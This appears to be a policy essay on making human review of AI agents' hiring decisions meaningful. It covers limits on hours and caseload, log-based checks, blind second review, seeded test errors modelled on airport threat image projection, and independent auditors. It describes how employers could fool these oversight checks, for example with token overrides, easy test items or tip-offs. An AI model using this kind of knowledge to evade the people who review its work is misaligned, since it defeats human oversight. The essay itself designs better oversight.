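Fixed limits are the same for a quiet afternoon and a hectic night. Under fatigue risk management, aviation regulators let an airline depart from standard duty limits if it collects data on its crews' fatigue and shows that its schedule is safe enough. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes one tool for this kind of assessment, an index that estimates risk from the type and length of shift, the number of shifts in a row, and the timing and length of breaks. The same review finds the evidence on breaks contradictory, and quotes the index's designers as saying that fatigue and risk follow different trends over working hours. A schedule may therefore be more dangerous even if it feels no more tiring.

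The employer also chooses which data to present, and may have a lot of money at stake. *Rethinking hours of service* (Vaidya, 2026) proposes letting truckers drive beyond 11 hours while sensors that track their eyes, heart rate and steering show that they are alert. The system could also order a driver to rest early, but the business case depends on the longer days. Vaidya, an engineer who used to work for the maker of the fatigue cameras in Pronto's application, estimates that one extra hour a day would earn more than $20,000 a year per truck and pay for the equipment in under six months. Employers have no comparable financial incentive to find that drivers should stop after nine hours.

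An alertness sensor would be even less useful for reviewers, since someone can be wide awake and approve everything. A better condition would require reviewers to catch as many errors on the new schedule as on the standard one. Suppose the agency wants ten-hour shifts, with nine hours of work. Each reviewer would have 459 minutes for review, so seven could do the work of nine on the standard schedule. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 75 per cent, the agency would need about 1,100 known errors under each schedule. If each reviewer were given five a day, the test would take more than six weeks on the new schedule alone.

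This is feasible for a large company but not for most small ones. The savings may also be too small to justify it, because seven people on ten-hour shifts are paid for 70 hours a day and nine people on eight-hour shifts are paid for 72. It makes sense to keep fixed limits as the default and let an employer exceed them only after a regulator has approved such a test and seen the results. Pronto failed to meet a similar burden of proof. This approach also requires a regulator with enough staff to read the data. Airlines have such a regulator, but most users of AI agents do not.

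### Targets and contractors

Employers can still turn a limit into a quota, as some laboratories did with Pap tests. A manager might tell every reviewer, even a new one, to finish 357 minutes' worth of actions a day. The rule can make this harder by limiting what the employer assigns without requiring the reviewer to finish it. If she takes eight minutes on a decision with an official time of six, the work she doesn't get to goes back into the queue, and the employer may not discipline her for it. If most people take eight minutes, the official time is too short and should go up.

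An employer could also move the work to people the rule doesn't cover. The agency might pay freelancers abroad ten cents for each routine check. A freelancer who spent a minute on each check would earn six euros an hour, and would have to finish one every 24 seconds to earn 15 euros. Freelancers often have no legal limit on their hours, and one who reviews for three companies may work a 14-hour day without any of the companies knowing.

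For this reason the limits should apply to the approval, whoever employs the reviewer. The company that uses the agent would have to show that a qualified person, whether staff or contractor, gave each approval within the limits on hours and caseload. It would need to ask freelancers to declare review work for other companies, and some would understate it because they need the income. Sending work abroad would still be lawful, and could spare reviewers in Europe from working at night.

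## How could an outsider tell whether review is real?

A reviewer who has six minutes for each decision may still approve it without reading the file, and the log will show the same approval either way. Limits on hours and caseload give her time to review properly, but an inspector needs other evidence to tell whether she does.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, asked employers about their automated hiring tools. Most said that their managers made the decisions, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. In one case, though, the tool scored candidates red, amber or green, and the manager only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. She had been trained to review everyone but concentrated on the green candidates. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. The time she spent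 on green candidates might have made her average review time look adequate, so an inspector should examine rejections and invitations separately.

### What the log can show

Time per decision is the easiest thing to measure, and it reveals reviews that were too fast to be real. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends allowing more time for each decision than a competent reviewer needs, then comparing the median review time with that allowance. But an employer can make reviews look long by having the software disable the "approve" button for six minutes. Such a delay may do little to improve the review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites experiments on difficult searches in which making people take longer did not reduce the number of rare targets they missed.

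A short review isn't always a bad one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

An inspector can also look at how often the reviewer overrides the agent. If 2 per cent of the agent's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who approves 1,000 in a row has missed about 20 mistakes. The ICO advised that risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). An employer can avoid the flag by telling reviewers to override a few decisions a day, whether or not they are wrong.

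Checking whether the refusals were correct would reveal this trick, but a reviewer who refuses only glaring mistakes would also score well on that check. The table compares three imaginary reviewers who each get 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. The careful one catches 80 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the good decisions.

| Reviewer | Refusals | Correct refusals | Accuracy of refusals | Mistakes approved |
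|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 26 | 16 | 62% | 4 |
| Refuses at random | 26 | 0 or 1 | about 2% | 19 or 20 |
| Refuses only glaring mistakes | 5 | 5 | 100% | 15 |

An outsider can't tell the careful reviewer from the random one by counting refusals, and ranking reviewers by accuracy puts the one who catches only glaring mistakes first. Candidates care most about the mistakes that reviewers approve, but the log doesn't show which approvals were mistakes.

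Written reasons would help an inspector judge refusals, and the ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to record them. But if only refusals need a reason, approving is less work. The agency could also ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals, although a hurried reviewer might have a chatbot write them. Some sound judgements are also hard to put into words. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but starts to doubt this because an algorithm has scored the candidate nine.

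### A second look at the same files

In a blind second review, another person examines a sample of files without seeing the agent's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. This can find mistakes that the first reviewer approved, but it takes a lot of time. The careful reviewer in the table leaves four mistakes among 974 approvals, so a sample of 250 files would contain about one. If she had refused files at random, it would contain about five. A second reviewer who never missed anything could therefore get a fair indication of whether the first was careful, but at six minutes per file, this would take 25 hours.

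Second reviewers also tend to miss what the first reviewer missed. Chen and Howe cite research in which this usually happened with rare targets. An employer could make agreement even more likely by giving the sample to someone with the same training and an equally long queue. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because two careful recruiters may differ about a candidate.

An easier check, also from *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. The agency could do this for one file in twenty. If she agrees with the agent much less often on those files than on the rest, the agent's proposals are probably swaying her.

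*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track whether a person reviewed each AI-generated output, and whether defects surfaced during review, before production, or afterwards. This relies on mistakes coming to light, so it would work less well in recruitment, where a wrongly rejected candidate rarely learns of the mistake.

An employer shouldn't present any of these sample checks as the review itself. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* explains that the ICO's 2026 draft guidance requires a human to assess every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

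### False weapons in real luggage

A tester who plants an error knows the right answer in advance. Many airports use this method, called threat image projection. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, she immediately learns whether it was a test. If it was, she examines the bag again without the false image. In the EU, screeners who score below a threshold must do more training.

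The scores reflect how well people find real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly one and a half times the odds of finding the item. But screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean someone would catch 90 per cent of real weapons.

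One reason may be that some test images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise these flaws get better at passing the test without getting better at finding weapons. The agency would have the same problem if one chatbot wrote all its test applications in the same style.

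It is less certain that test images keep detection high, because Buser and colleagues had no comparison airport without them. The best support comes from experiments on rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, and the only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin reports that airport screeners in another study spotted more threats during such a burst and kept some of the improvement when threats became rare again. Chen and Howe note that the effect fades within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to seed errors continually.

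Seeding errors probably helps because it makes errors less rare. Suppose the agency's agents get 1 per cent of their 360 daily candidate decisions wrong, or between three and four a day. The airport in Buser's study added test threats to 2.9 per cent of bags. At that rate the agency would add about ten errors a day, and its reviewers would face about 14 instead of four. Candidates benefit from the extra alertness this creates if the agency seeds errors all year. But because the test itself makes reviewers more alert, an inspector who seeds errors for only one week will probably see better results than reviewers achieve in the other 51.

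The extra alertness also brings false alarms. Chen and Howe had volunteers search for faint discs that resembled tumours. Either two people read each image, or one person did and the time saved went on extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. With the extra images, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without did not clearly improve. In a similar experiment with letters, people given extra images took 23 seconds to decide that a target was absent, compared with 14 under double reading.

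Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. But only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, and one reader with extra images did about as well as two readers without them. False alarms would also matter less to the agency than to a breast clinic, because a wrong objection to a rejection means someone has to read the file again, while a false alarm at the clinic means a healthy woman has to come back for more tests.

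Seeded errors may also help reviewers catch only the kinds of mistake they imitate. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people saw a water bottle in 44 per cent of images, but this did not help them notice a gun that appeared in 1 per cent. If the agency seeds only wrong dates, its reviewers may still miss that the agent marks candidates down for time on parental leave.

### How many seeded errors?

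Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a reviewer catches 90 per cent of seeded errors or only 70 per cent. The usual approximation for the number of errors needed is

**n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.7)]² = 19.3, so 20**

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of failing a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors, and the 0.842 to an 80 per cent chance of failing one who catches 70 per cent. A reviewer fails if she catches 15 or fewer of the 20 errors. The exact probabilities are 4 and 76 per cent, so the approximation is slightly optimistic about detecting the worse reviewer. Reviewing the 20 errors takes two hours, compared with 25 hours for the blind second review.

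The formula assumes that the reviewer is good until the test shows otherwise. If the employer instead has to prove that she catches more than 70 per cent, the number required rises to 26. Distinguishing a catch rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent requires 69.

Ranking reviewers against each other takes even more test items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year, average scores had risen so much that the same reliability required 189 images. Either the screeners had improved or they had come to know the images, and the data can't show which. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which by then required 324 images.

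These calculations are useless if the errors are too easy. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of realistic errors may catch every application with a birth date in the future. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent, but an employer who wants to pass would keep the easy errors. The employer might not need the supplier's help to do this. According to *Rapiscan Threat Image Projection*, a product page from the manufacturer Rapiscan Systems, a supervisor can change how often test images appear, which categories they come from and what is in the library.

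### Who should run the tests?

At San Francisco's airport, managers helped staff pass covert tests. Between August 2003 and May 2004, control-room staff followed undercover testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, and sent descriptions of them to the checkpoints before the testers arrived, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006). Officials of both the federal security agency and the private contractor, Covenant, were involved. The federal managers denied ordering staff to send the descriptions, but Covenant's staff gave evidence that one federal manager had.

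An outside auditor may be no better if the employer chooses and pays for the audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who cheated could lose their licence. Even with these rules, a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than taking the measurements would have cost.

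Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly chose half for a package of four changes:

- chance, rather than the plant, decided which auditor it got;
- a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring;
- a technical agency repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning;
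- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The package cut such false reports by 80 per cent, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, and factory emissions are easier to measure than judgement about job candidates. Still, a regulator could copy the whole package by collecting a fee from companies that use AI agents, assigning each company a tester at random, and having someone else check a fifth of the tests.

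A regulator could also run the tests itself, but it may not act on the results. In 2015, federal testers got weapons or fake explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. Four years later, *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the airport security agency had become better at running covert tests but that its process for fixing the weaknesses had not fully worked. In 2026, the agency had gone five months without responding to another critical report, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. A failed test should therefore have consequences that don't depend on an official deciding to act.

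Workers' representatives know how the work is really done, but they may also want to protect their members from embarrassing results, so they would be better suited to inspecting the employer than to marking the tests. In New South Wales, the Digital Work Systems law of 2026 allows union officials with a safety permit to inspect software, including algorithms, when they investigate a suspected safety breach, according to Global Workplace Insider's *NSW Parliament passes Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026). A union official could use this power to find out how many files an employer's software sends each reviewer.

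The agency would still have to help, because it knows its agents' mistakes best. It could give the tester every error it has found, and the tester could choose from these, add others and decide when to insert them. The software would need to remove each test application as soon as the reviewer had decided on it, so that no invented candidate took a real one's place.

### Protecting the reviewer

The descriptions in the San Francisco tip-offs stopped because a Covenant employee in the control room refused to send them and urged managers to intervene. Checkpoint supervisors continued to hear when a test was starting until January 2005. A screener who had reported the practice to management in November 2004 sued for wrongful dismissal three months later. Employees who report such practices need somewhere outside the company to report to and protection from dismissal. The EU's Platform Work Directive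 already forbids reprisals against people who oversee platforms' algorithms.

A reviewer also needs to be able to stop the agents without risking her job, even if she turns out to be wrong. Suppose she notices that an agent has misread three foreign degrees in an hour and pauses it until someone can investigate. If the errors were a coincidence, the agency has lost an afternoon of the agent's work, but if it disciplines her for that, her colleagues will hesitate to pause the next agent that really is at fault.

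Output targets can be a less visible penalty for refusing files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding a system should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". If an approval takes six minutes and a refusal takes ten because it requires a written reason, a reviewer who refuses ten files in a day falls 40 minutes behind one who refuses none. Crediting her with the extra four minutes per refusal would remove that penalty. She should also be free to return files she has no time to examine.

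The New South Wales law addresses the causes of such pressure by requiring businesses to consider whether software that allocates work creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics or excessive monitoring. This seems to cover an approval queue that sends a reviewer one file after another. According to OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, the state's work-safety minister said that if a company delegates tasks to a harmful algorithm, "managers are responsible for the human impact". But most of the law had no start date when it passed, according to Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*. Because the law protects workers' health and safety, it doesn't require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors.

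If the tests show that review is failing, the employer should be penalized, since it sets the caseload. Otherwise it could dismiss the reviewer and change nothing else. The existing rule for Pap tests would be a suitable model. A laboratory that exceeds its daily limit must rescreen all of that day's slides. Similarly, if the agency's team failed its test, the agency could have to review four weeks of candidate decisions again, which would mean 7,200 files and 720 hours of work. Unlike a fine, this might also help some of the people whose applications nobody read.

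### Measuring reviewers without speeding them up

Reviewers have good reason to dislike this measurement, because an employer that installs eye-tracking or records every keystroke to prove that they are paying attention can also use the data to speed them up. Buser and colleagues report that some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on test images. Seeded errors are less intrusive than most alternatives, because they show whether the reviewer noticed a mistake without recording where she looked or how long she paused. The tester needs only her answers to the test files and can delete the timings.

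It also matters whether the employer sees results for each person or only for the team. With about ten seeded errors a day, the agency's team of nine would reach 20 in two days, while each reviewer would need about three and a half weeks. A manager also can't use team results to single anyone out. If the whole team misses too many errors, the employer controls the likely causes, such as caseload or training.

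But a team average can hide one very weak reviewer. If eight people each catch 90 per cent of errors and the ninth catches 45 per cent, the team average is 85 per cent, but candidates whose files go to the ninth reviewer get half as much protection as the others. Individual results would eventually identify that reviewer, but they could mislead after only 20 errors, because someone who catches 17 of 20 might have a true rate anywhere between about 64 and 95 per cent.

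As a compromise, the tester could send each reviewer her own results and give the employer only the team's. The tester could offer training to a reviewer who did badly, and tell the employer about her only if she still did badly over the next hundred errors, which would take about four months. By then an unlucky start would matter little. Meanwhile, a weak reviewer would still be deciding on real candidates, so someone else would have to check her rejections. At a company with only one reviewer, the team's result is hers, so the tester could tell the employer only whether she passed.
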